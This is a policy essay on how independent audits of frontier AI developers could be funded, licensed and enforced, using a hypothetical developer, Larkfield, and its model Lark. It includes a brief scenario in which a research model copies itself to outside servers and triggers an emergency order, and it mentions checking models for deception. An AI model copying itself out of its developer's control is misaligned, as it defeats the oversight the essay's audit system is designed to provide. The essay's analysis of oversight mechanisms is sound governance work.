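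However, an insurer cares most about the losses it has agreed to cover. Suppose Larkfield's policy pays out at most $200 million. If Lark helped someone cause a $50 billion disaster, the insurer would lose $200 million, the same as in a $500 million disaster. It would therefore have more reason to pay for a check on whether Lark deletes customers' files, a problem that might lead to claims every month, than for a search for the worst dangers. Brundage and colleagues also expect insurance to work best for everyday risks from using AI. Some insurers are trying to exclude AI from their policies. AIUC is also hardly a neutral judge of how much auditing the world needs, because it writes the standard that its customers must meet, helps to fund AVERI and employs two of Brundage's co-authors.

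Public funding would keep auditors from depending on developers for money, and AISI shows that a government can build a capable team. Public funding is the natural choice for work that needs classified information. But taxpayers would be paying to check some very well-funded companies, and the auditors' budget would depend on politicians whom those companies lobby. Governments can also spend modest sums on training and tools. Brown reports that Britain has set aside £11 million for a fund to improve AI assurance.

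For now, donors pay for much of the work. METR's income in 2024 was $13.6 million, of which 99.7 per cent came from contributions. Twelve AAL-2 audits a year at $1 million each would use up nearly all of that. Donors have done a great deal to get the field started, but they can stop giving, and it would be odd for a legal duty on some of the world's richest companies to depend on donations.

A levy paid into an independent pool seems the best of these options for legally required audits. It would take time to set up because someone would have to create a body to run it. In the meantime, letting developers pay is better than having no audits, provided they cannot easily dismiss an auditor who criticises them.

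### Clients, donors and friends

Accountants limit how much of a firm's income can come from one client, often to 10 or 15 per cent of its yearly fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits would suit frontier AI, and the arithmetic supports them. A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get almost 17 per cent of its income from each. It would need a seventh client to get below 15 per cent and an eleventh to get below 10. A big accounting firm would meet either limit easily. A strict rule could therefore push out the specialists who understand models best, and leave the work to firms that have to hire them as subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit might be necessary, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

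Cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors raise a similar problem, because former employees often know where to look and a two-year ban would exclude many of the few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee do a narrow technical task on an audit as a subcontractor, but not lead it. For example, an engineer who built Lark's filters might explain to the auditors how the logs work, while someone else decided whether the filters were good enough. A cooling-off period should also apply to auditors who move to developers, so that a lead auditor could not accept a job at Larkfield the week after signing its report.

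Many experts in the field also own shares in frontier companies, and staff who leave a private company often can't sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose any they own. They do not settle harder cases, such as a pension fund with small stakes in many companies.

Auditors' social ties to the companies they audit are harder to regulate than their shareholdings. In September, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it had too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants,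 which generally treat having lived with or dated someone at the client as a conflict, would probably disqualify METR.

Critics are right to question METR's authority, since Anthropic invited METR in and could ask it to leave. The social ties between the two are also a weakness, but a rule could keep the people with the closest ties off particular audits. METR has publicly questioned Anthropic's claims several times, which is some evidence that friendship has not silenced it.

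Evaluators have also faced the opposite complaint. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about disasters caused by AI. The critics presumably suspect that these evaluators will exaggerate the danger. METR's record does not fit that suspicion very well, because it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's current models is low. Still, an audit is of little use if many readers distrust the auditor, so there is good reason to have auditors with different backgrounds and funding.

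The nonprofits have set themselves different rules about funding. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it has a small contract with the European AI Office. According to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*, AVERI's donors also include no frontier developers, but they do include several current and former employees of such companies, none of them executives. No single donor provides most of its funding. METR's rule is safer for an organisation that audits, since the value of an employee's shares may depend on the auditor's findings. AVERI needs the rule less because it mainly studies auditing, although it also plans some pilot audits.

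Neither organisation is entirely independent of the developers' resources. METR relies on extensive free access to their models, and five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered AVERI the same. An auditor could lose this access as easily as a fee. If Larkfield cut off METR's free access after a critical report, METR would have to find several hundred thousand dollars or do less work. A contract could guarantee access for the whole audit, or the common pool could fund it at the price other customers pay.

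## What would regulators have to build?

If developers paid for audits through a common pool, somebody would have to collect the money and assign the auditors. Whoever pays, an audit system also needs a public authority to do at least six jobs.

| Public job | What it would involve at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Set minimum criteria | Decide what Larkfield's safety framework must cover and what counts as good enough |
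| License auditors | Decide whether a particular firm may assess Lark |
| Inspect their work | Send a second team to repeat part of an assessment |
| Receive full reports | Read the passages that Larkfield removes from the public version |
| Act on them | Order a repair, impose a fine or stop a release |
| Revise the rules | Drop a test that newer models have made useless |

Illinois has given its officials only some of these jobs. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, covers all six, though some in little detail. Even if it never passes, it is worth studying closely because it specifies who must report what to whom, and by what date.

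### Where the bill stands

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It has not become law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of a broader plan called the Great American AI Act.

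The July text is out of date on state law. It would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning audits, transparency or incident reports on catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

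The revised FRONTIER Act has two rivals. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft outlined in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The other is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They call the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive.

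None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form this year. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), and any bill still pending when the old Congress ends has to start again. The details below come from the July text.

### Two tiers of developer

The bill would treat developers differently according to their size, measured over the previous 36 months.

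| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What the outsider asks | Did the company follow its safety framework? | The same, and are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Who does the work | A third party with "demonstrated competence" | The same, plus a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |
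| How often | Every year | Every year, plus continuing assessment by the IVO |

The yearly compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, and the auditor would not need a licence. But the bill would give the auditor access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as records. Larkfield would therefore find it hard to refuse an interview, though it could still forbid note-taking.

The rules for very large developers are more ambitious. An IVO would have to judge whether Larkfield's 60 per cent limit was sensible, and its work would also cover models that only the company's own staff use.

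To reach a verdict, the IVO needs a definition of "good enough". Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose Lark's benefits are worth $2 billion a year and the worst plausible disaster would do $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of that disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected damage is $100 million and Lark passes easily, but if the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $10 billion and Lark fails. The verdict changes at 1 in 500, and nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to know whether Lark's is higher or lower than that.

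The definition would also let a very profitable or useful model pass with more risk than a mediocre one. Economists would find that normal, but the people who bear the risk may not be the people who get the benefits. The IVO would also have to estimate those benefits, which biosecurity experts have no special training to do.

The new official in charge, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments. The quality of the system would depend heavily on these rules, which could replace the cost-benefit calculation with something an auditor can check, such as a list of attacks that every filter must withstand.

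### One cycle of assessment

Suppose Larkfield has grown into a very large developer, and its IVO finishes a report on March 1. The report concludes that Lark's biology filter is too weak and recommends two repairs.

| Latest date | What must happen |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The IVO sends the full report to the Under Secretary and Larkfield at the same time |
| March 15 | Larkfield tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the two repairs |
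| March 22 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| March 31 | Larkfield files its response and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| September 1 | The IVO sends its next report |

Sending the report to Larkfield and the government at the same time is a simple and valuable protection, because Larkfield could not ask for a softer draft before the government saw the finding. The company would also lose the chance to correct honest mistakes first, but the IVO could check its facts with Larkfield while writing the report.

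The IVO may report more often than every six months if it thinks the risks justify it. It must also send an extra report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because Lark has gained an unexpected ability. Larkfield would then have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion. These rules do much to solve the problem of audit results going out of date.

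Larkfield could remove trade secrets and several other kinds of sensitive information from the public version, but only as far as reasonably necessary. If federal officials or a participating state attorney general thought it had removed too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to compare the two versions and decide. Publishing an over-redacted report would violate the bill, which allows fines of up to $1 million a day. The public could not obtain the full report through a freedom of information request.

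The bill is less clear about whether officials would receive the full version of the yearly compliance audit, though Congress could fix this with one sentence. One clause gives officials access to a redacted copy, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

There is a bigger gap after March 22. Suppose Larkfield replies that it will make one of the two repairs next year, and the IVO answers that this is not enough. The July text would fine Larkfield for missing the filing date, refusing access or misleading the government, but it does not clearly require Larkfield to make the repair. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, which would presumably find the same weak filter, and could perhaps write a rule requiring some repairs. Beyond that, the main remedy is an emergency order, available only for a present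 or impending catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, similarly complains that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events.

Factories in Gujarat cleaned up only where they expected severe penalties, so it would be worth giving the regulator an intermediate power. It could set a deadline for a particular repair and fine Larkfield for each day the repair was late. To protect Larkfield from an IVO with unusual views, the regulator could be required to get a second opinion before using this power.

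### Getting a licence and losing it

An organisation applying to become an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would recommend and follow up repairs, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would approve the plan only if every part was adequate and the applicant had shown it was independent of the AI industry.

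This lets different IVOs try different methods, which is sensible while nobody knows the best one. One IVO could look inside models for signs of deception, while another relied on long interviews and computing records. But developers would choose their own IVO, so they might pick the one whose plan was easiest to satisfy. Minimum requirements for all assessments would limit this, and so would publishing enough of each plan for outsiders to compare them.

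"Independence from the AI industry" will be hard to define. An IVO's largest customer would presumably be a very large developer, and a big accounting firm might also sell that developer tax advice. The bill's ban on fees that depend on the result covers only the yearly compliance audit, and the Under Secretary would write the equivalent rules for IVOs. The July text also doesn't stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report, though a fixed term of, say, three years would help prevent this.

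The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on grounds including a misleading plan, lost independence, methods that technology has made obsolete, and a failure to follow the plan that seriously impairs the work. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer then failed to make.

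That exception gives IVOs a strong reason to report bad news. If Larkfield's IVO reported that the biology filter was too weak and somebody later misused Lark, the IVO would keep its licence and Larkfield would take the blame. The exception might also encourage an IVO to recommend 90 repairs, so that whatever went wrong would be on the list. The regulator could discourage this by making IVOs rank their recommendations and say which ones the favourable verdict depended on.

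Revocation is also a drastic penalty in a field with few auditors. If there were only three IVOs, revoking one licence might leave two developers without an assessor and overload the remaining IVOs. To avoid this, a regulator might ignore faults it ought to punish. The July text contains no fines for IVOs. Financial regulators can fine an audit firm, bar one partner or require extra training, and an AI regulator would need a similar range of penalties.

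### Should auditors be immune from lawsuits?

The bill would bar lawsuits against a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for claims of "willful misconduct" brought by a person who was seriously injured, or by the representative of someone killed or seriously injured. Plaintiffs would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand documents until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

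The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency treatments. It covers someone who acts intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knows there is no justification, and disregards an obvious risk that is very likely to outweigh any benefit. Even extreme carelessness doesn't qualify. Because the exception covers only death and physical injury, a company that lost $5 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied on purpose.

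There is a good case for some protection. The bill sets the same thresholds for a catastrophe as Illinois does, so a claim could reach $1 billion, more than 70 times METR's income in 2024. No small specialist could risk that, and insurers might refuse to cover it. That would leave the market to organisations rich enough to fight a lawsuit or with little to lose from one. Victims could still sue the developer, which made the model, decided to release it and earned the money from it.

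The objection is that liability makes people careful, and the bill removes it from the judgement that matters most. An IVO that skipped half its tests to meet a deadline would probably be guilty of negligence, but not of wilful wrongdoing. It might lose its licence, but for a big accounting firm that could mean closing one small department. Victims would also have nobody left to sue if a disaster bankrupted the developer.

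The immunity also seems to favour lenient auditors over strict ones. It applies to claims connected with a catastrophe that has happened, so it would protect an IVO that had been too lenient from the victims' claims. If Larkfield sued over a harsh but honest report, there would have been no catastrophe, and the IVO would apparently have no protection. The auditors who check compliance for the smaller developers would get no protection in either case, because they have no licence.

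A better rule would protect an IVO from retaliation by developers when it reports in good faith. After a catastrophe, the IVO would remain liable for gross negligence, up to a cap such as ten times its yearly fee. For a yearly fee of $3 million, the cap would be $30 million, which is enough to make a firm supervise its staff and perhaps low enough to insure. The multiple is a guess and would be worth checking with insurers before it becomes law.

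### Stopping a dangerous model

If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

Suppose Larkfield's IVO reaches that conclusion on June 1, after finding that a research model has begun copying itself to outside servers. The IVO must notify the Secretary by June 4. On June 5 the Secretary issues a provisional order stopping all use of the model. Larkfield normally has a right to be heard first, but the Secretary can skip this if there isn't time. The order also binds Larkfield's affiliates. Unless the order provides otherwise, it applies to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its output, so Larkfield could not avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

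The provisional order could last at most 45 days, until July 20. Larkfield could ask for a hearing by June 15, and the Secretary would have up to 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on July 15, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order. A Secretary who missed July 20 could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed, but each renewal requires a new finding that the danger still exists.

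These limits are justified because a politician with the power to switch off a company's main product could abuse it. A rival might lobby for an order, or the White House might threaten one to punish a company for its politics. The bill requires the Secretary to give written reasons and prove the case at the hearing, and it lets a federal court review a final order. It also makes this process the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

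But the bill says only that the Secretary "may" act, not that the Secretary must. If the IVO was right about the research model and the Secretary did nothing, the bill would not require anyone to explain why. Participating state attorneys general could receive the IVO's reports and sue over violations, but they could not issue an emergency order. Requiring the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within, say, five days, with a copy to Congress, would take little work and make neglect harder to hide.

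### Rules that can only loosen

The Under Secretary would review the requirements for safety frameworks every year and the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending every two years. But the bill would allow the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds, which makes sense as prices rise and computing power becomes commonplace. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, or on a much smaller budget, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover that company. The regulator should be able to lower the thresholds too, perhaps with a longer notice period than for raising them.

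The bill does better at identifying who is covered. Every large developer would have to register with the Under Secretary before building or running a frontier model, and the list of registered developers would be public. New York City never had such a list for its hiring-software audits.

It also requires developers and IVOs to keep full assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years. But it has no detailed rule on what records Larkfield must make while training and testing Lark. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The Under Secretary could close this gap by including basic logs in the minimum requirements for a framework.

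### California starts with the auditors

California took a different route with SB 813, which became law on September 9, 2026. According to the legislature's digest of the final version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to act on selecting and regulating IVOs. The agency will designate organisations as IVOs based on their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measurements and methods for doing so. It must also hold working groups to help identify standards, and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. Each IVO will report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

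The digest does not mention any duty for developers to hire an IVO, but California's designations could still be useful in Illinois. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" without deciding who qualifies, and a Californian designation would be good evidence of competence. However, California's deadline is the day the Illinois duty begins, so the first Illinois audits may come too early to benefit.

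SB 813 was originally a much more powerful bill. In an early version, the attorney general would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models as acceptably safe. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could prove otherwise. Developers would have had equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. This shield for developers was worse than the FRONTIER Act's proposed shield for auditors, because developers have the most control over the danger.

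Legislators dropped that idea, then considered and dropped a new state commission for AI standards. One later version would have taken effect only if AB 1405, a separate bill on registering AI auditors, also passed. The final digest contains no such condition and refers to "designated" organisations where an earlier version had "registered" ones. Old summaries of SB 813 therefore give a badly wrong idea of the law.

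In November, a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published advice on carrying out SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for lawmakers. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for good evidence, society may suffer serious harm in the meantime. SB 53 tries to avoid this by trusting companies to design and disclose their own precautions, while public bodies check those disclosures and collect evidence for better rules later.

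Singer and colleagues think early decisions about details will shape the system for years. Those decisions include which companies the rules cover, how specific a framework must be and which incident reports officials read first. They call SB 53 a critical first step and say California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Their reasoning is persuasive, but California still does not require audits, which leaves the "verify" half of "trust but verify" weak.

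This field is also small. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its 13 writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### Who would work for the regulator?

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong analysis, points out that a single line among the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary who must write these rules and license these auditors. The July text sets no budget or staffing level, and the fee developers pay would cover only their registration.

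A rough count gives some idea of the work. Suppose the bill covered twelve developers, six of them very large. Each year the office would receive at least:

- 12 compliance audits;
- 12 assessment reports from IVOs, and the developers' 12 responses;
- 48 summaries of the risks from models in internal use, one per developer every three months.

That is 84 documents a year, some of them hundreds of pages long, not counting any prompted by incidents or emergencies. Reading them would not take a huge staff, but checking them would take more people. If each IVO kept six people at its developer all year, repeating a fifth of their work would take about seven full-time specialists. The office might manage with 30 to 50 skilled staff in total, including people to write rules, examine licence applications and prepare emergency orders. This is a guess, but it suggests that finding the right people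 would be harder than paying for them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, is the obvious place to find some of them. An earlier draft of the wider legislation would have established CAISI by statute and had it develop voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill does not mention CAISI. That looks like a missed opportunity, since the Secretary may need a technical assessment before making an emergency order final, and CAISI's staff already test models. But CAISI is small and relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, and companies might be less open with testers who worked for the body that could fine them. Congress could keep testing and enforcement in separate teams and let the regulator call on CAISI's experts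 when it needed them.

Somebody also has to inspect the auditors. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But these checks would be discretionary, and an official who was short of staff or reluctant to annoy the industry could go years without ordering any. A fixed rule, such as repeating a random fifth of every assessment each year, would be harder to neglect.

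Congress could instead create a separate overseer modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of public companies. A levy on companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so it does not have to compete with other agencies for federal money. It can also pay more than the civil service, which would help an AI overseer recruit. But the levy did not protect the PCAOB's chair from losing the job after a change of government, and a full board with its own headquarters would be too large for a profession with perhaps five firms. A small inspection unit with its own levy and a director on a fixed term would provide most of the benefit, and it could grow if the profession did.

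Britain has begun with the auditors' training and conduct. In September 2025 its technology department published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British term for this kind of checking. The department planned to bring together professional bodies and other experts to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills an auditor needs and work out what information companies should share. It saw these as steps towards certifying or registering individual auditors. The plan covers AI of every kind, so it would help a bank that wants its lending software checked more than anyone trying to audit Larkfield. It also doesn't require developers to accept an audit. But a licensing office that had to write an examination in 180 days could use the description of skills as a starting point.

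### One audit for several governments

Larkfield might soon need a compliance audit for Illinois, an outside evaluation of Lark for the EU's Code of Practice, an assessment for Washington and an auditor's report for its own board under the White House accord. If four teams each asked for the same logs and interviewed the same engineers, both Larkfield and the auditors would waste months, and there are already too few auditors.

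A federal law could remove some of this duplication by overriding state laws, as the July bill would have done. But that bill might have left gaps. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue but less than $1 billion in AI spending over three years could have been subject to the Illinois audit requirement and exempt from the federal one. The bill would also have blocked state rules as soon as it took effect, while the first federal audits would have come a year or more after it passed. If Congress had passed it just before the end of 2027, the Illinois requirement could have ended before any audit reports were produced.

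If the states keep their laws, governments will need mutual recognition, in which one government accepts work done for another. The easiest form is to recognise the auditor, so that an organisation licensed in Washington would not have to prove its competence again in California. Accreditation bodies in many countries already have agreements of this kind for testing laboratories.

Governments could also share evidence. Larkfield's auditor could rerun the 200 questions once, check the record of model versions once and interview each engineer once, then put everything in a single file. The auditor could use that file to write one opinion for Illinois on whether Larkfield had followed its framework, and another for Washington on whether the framework was good enough. An evaluator working under the EU's Code could use the test results and add any risks that the American laws leave out. This would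 save most of the effort, because collecting evidence takes much longer than writing it up.

Accepting another government's conclusion is much harder. Illinois audits check whether a company kept its promises, so the EU could not rely on a favourable Illinois report to assess the risk from a model. Even where two laws require auditors to assess the same thing, governments may disagree about how much risk is tolerable. If every country had to accept every other country's conclusions, developers would go to the most lenient one.

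Before sharing evidence, regulators would have to agree on a common list of records, a common way of describing tests and rules for handling secrets. American regulators could not simply send Brussels a file that contained classified weapons research, for example. Regulators would also have to trust each other's supervision of auditors, and joint inspections would be a good way to build that trust. An inspector from the EU's AI Office and an American one could repeat part of Lark's assessment together. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no provision for recognising foreign assessors or sharing their evidence, and it would be easier to add one before each government has built its own system.

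## Should independent audits become a general requirement?

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to their social media posts and urges every frontier developer to admit such evaluators. These posts do not oblige the companies to admit anyone. People who want the law to require audits disagree about what auditors should judge and what developers should get in return.

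### Who wants what

AVERI, Brundage's institute, wants audits of whole companies. Fathom, another nonprofit, developed the idea of independent verification organizations and promotes it to lawmakers across the United States. It wants licensed verifiers to compete, because AI changes faster than Congress can write rules. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act but asked for stronger powers to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. It takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial interest in the outcome, though its reputation depends on this one approach.

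Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for federal law in June. The table compares Anthropic (2026) with OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders would do | Publish their own view of the developer's catastrophic risks | Audit compliance every year; certified assessors would also make periodic technical assessments |
| When it would start | Within six months of the law passing | In stages, as the government's testing centre, CAISI, gains staff and money |
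| State laws | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strict | Give way to the federal law on frontier risks |
| Could the government block a model? | Yes, as one option, with limits on its use | No, it would test models and recommend safeguards |
| Legal protection for complying | None | No "blanket" protection |

In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, and explained that the company had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in AI capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that the company also supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits.

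Both companies already admit assessors, so a mandate would burden them less than a rival that admits none. Self-interest does not explain everything they propose, though. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases, which would take away its freedom to choose METR.

Google's and Meta's positions are less clear. Google signed both the EU's Code of Practice and the White House accord, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was one of the five leaders who called for embedded evaluators. Meta signed the accord but not the Code, and the evaluators' letter cites no similar call from Meta. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, still described outside assessments as something to use "where appropriate".

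Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, not start-ups, and does not want the rules used to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can test such a model without the developer's permission, but an auditor would have to finish before release, because afterwards nobody can recall the model or stop users from removing its filters.

Obernolte and Trahan's wider AI bill met opposition when they circulated a draft in June. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a tech industry group, who said that the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, by contrast, said that the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

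The Center for Democracy and Technology's support for outside assessments depends on their design. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says they could reduce conflicts of interest but will work only if eight conditions hold. A companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly built system could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

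### Testing the case for a mandate

The supporters' reasons fit together into one argument:

1. Developers know things about the risks of their models that outsiders cannot see.
2. They have commercial reasons not to look too hard for problems, or not to report them all.
3. Many of the people a model could harm are not its customers, so the market gives developers too little reason to protect them.
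4. Competition punishes a developer that accepts strict scrutiny while its rivals refuse it.
5. The law should therefore make every frontier developer admit independent auditors.

The evidence that developers have private information is very good. For example, Anthropic was less sure in private than in public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Sometimes the developer doesn't know the answer itself, as when Anthropic first replied to METR about training pressure. An auditor who asks good questions can help in both cases.

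Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they decide whether their systems are safe while racing to ship products and satisfy investors, as Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out. Government institutes test models too, although developers usually decide whether to let them, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or vendors they select. A conflict of interest does not prove dishonesty, as OpenAI's own disclosures about the Hugging Face break-in showed. An auditor whom the developer pays also has a conflict, so hiring one helps only if the auditor has less to lose than the developer from unfavorable findings.

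Suppose Lark could cause a $50 billion disaster, and Larkfield's business is worth $2 billion. A $1 million audit that lowered the yearly chance of the disaster by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $5 million a year to society. Larkfield's owners would not buy it, because they cannot lose more than their $2 billion and outsiders would bear the rest of the harm, so the audit would be worth only $200,000 a year to them. The audit is worth its price to society if it lowers the chance by at least 1 in 50,000, but to Larkfield only if it lowers the chance by at least 1 in 2,000. Nobody knows how much a real audit would lower it, but the gap between those thresholds is a good reason not to leave the decision to Larkfield.

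The evidence about competition is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors access before any American law required it, so a company will evidently accept some scrutiny even if its competitors do not. Competition matters more when an audit could delay a release. Even then, a US mandate would equalise the burden only among companies subject to it, and a Chinese developer with no American business could ignore it.

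Even if all four claims are true, a mandate could still fail if auditors miss the dangers or nobody acts on what they find. Gujarat required audits, but they were unreliable until researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. The case for requiring audits is therefore also a case for setting rules on how auditors are chosen, paid and checked.

### False reassurance

Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow job and writes a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. This mistake can leave people less safe than they were without the audit. Suppose hospitals' own checks catch 30 per cent of the serious faults in Lark, and an audit would catch 40 per cent. If the two caught faults independently, together they would catch 58 per cent. If the hospitals stopped checking because they had seen the audit, only 40 per cent would be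 caught. If the audit were weaker and caught only 20 per cent, fewer faults would be caught than with the hospitals' checks and no audit.

The best defence is to control what companies may say about an audit. A law could forbid Larkfield to advertise Lark as "independently audited" unless it disclosed in the same advertisement what the auditor examined, how long the audit took and what it left out. This would also make a three-week audit less useful for marketing than a thorough one.

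### Capture by the audited companies

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence rules in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard, have many gaps. Evaluators use its checklist to report whether anyone on the evaluation works for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but not whether anyone recently left such a job or hopes to start one soon. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No" to the question about employment. METR disclosed the talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures.

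AEF-1's rule on competitors is also weak. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it, but the stake alone would not bar Goodfire from doing the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Older professions have conflict-of-interest rules that AI evaluators could copy. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The two main American heart associations let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. Both rules would suit a field with few experts, because neither shuts anyone out completely.

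Some supporters expect auditors to stay honest to protect their reputations. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that one case of fraud can destroy an audit firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen after Enron. But Andersen had the same incentive to protect its reputation when it approved Enron's accounts.

The risk that developers will capture their auditors is a better argument for strict rules than for leaving audits voluntary. At present, a developer that dislikes its evaluator can stop admitting any evaluators. Under a mandate, Larkfield could replace its auditor but would still need one. Its influence over the auditor would weaken further if auditors were assigned at random, as Anthropic suggests, or if a clearinghouse handled accreditation and funding, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes.

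### Entrenchment of large companies

Rules that require a lot of paperwork favour the largest developers, who help write the thresholds and audit templates that others then have to use, according to an analyst named Gogia. Quoted on longform.social about OpenAI's proposal, Gogia said this kind of governance can come to protect established companies from competition while looking like a sign of maturity.

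Thresholds would spare smaller developers most of the direct cost of audits. Anthropic's proposal would cover a developer only if it trained models using more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would fall well below those thresholds.

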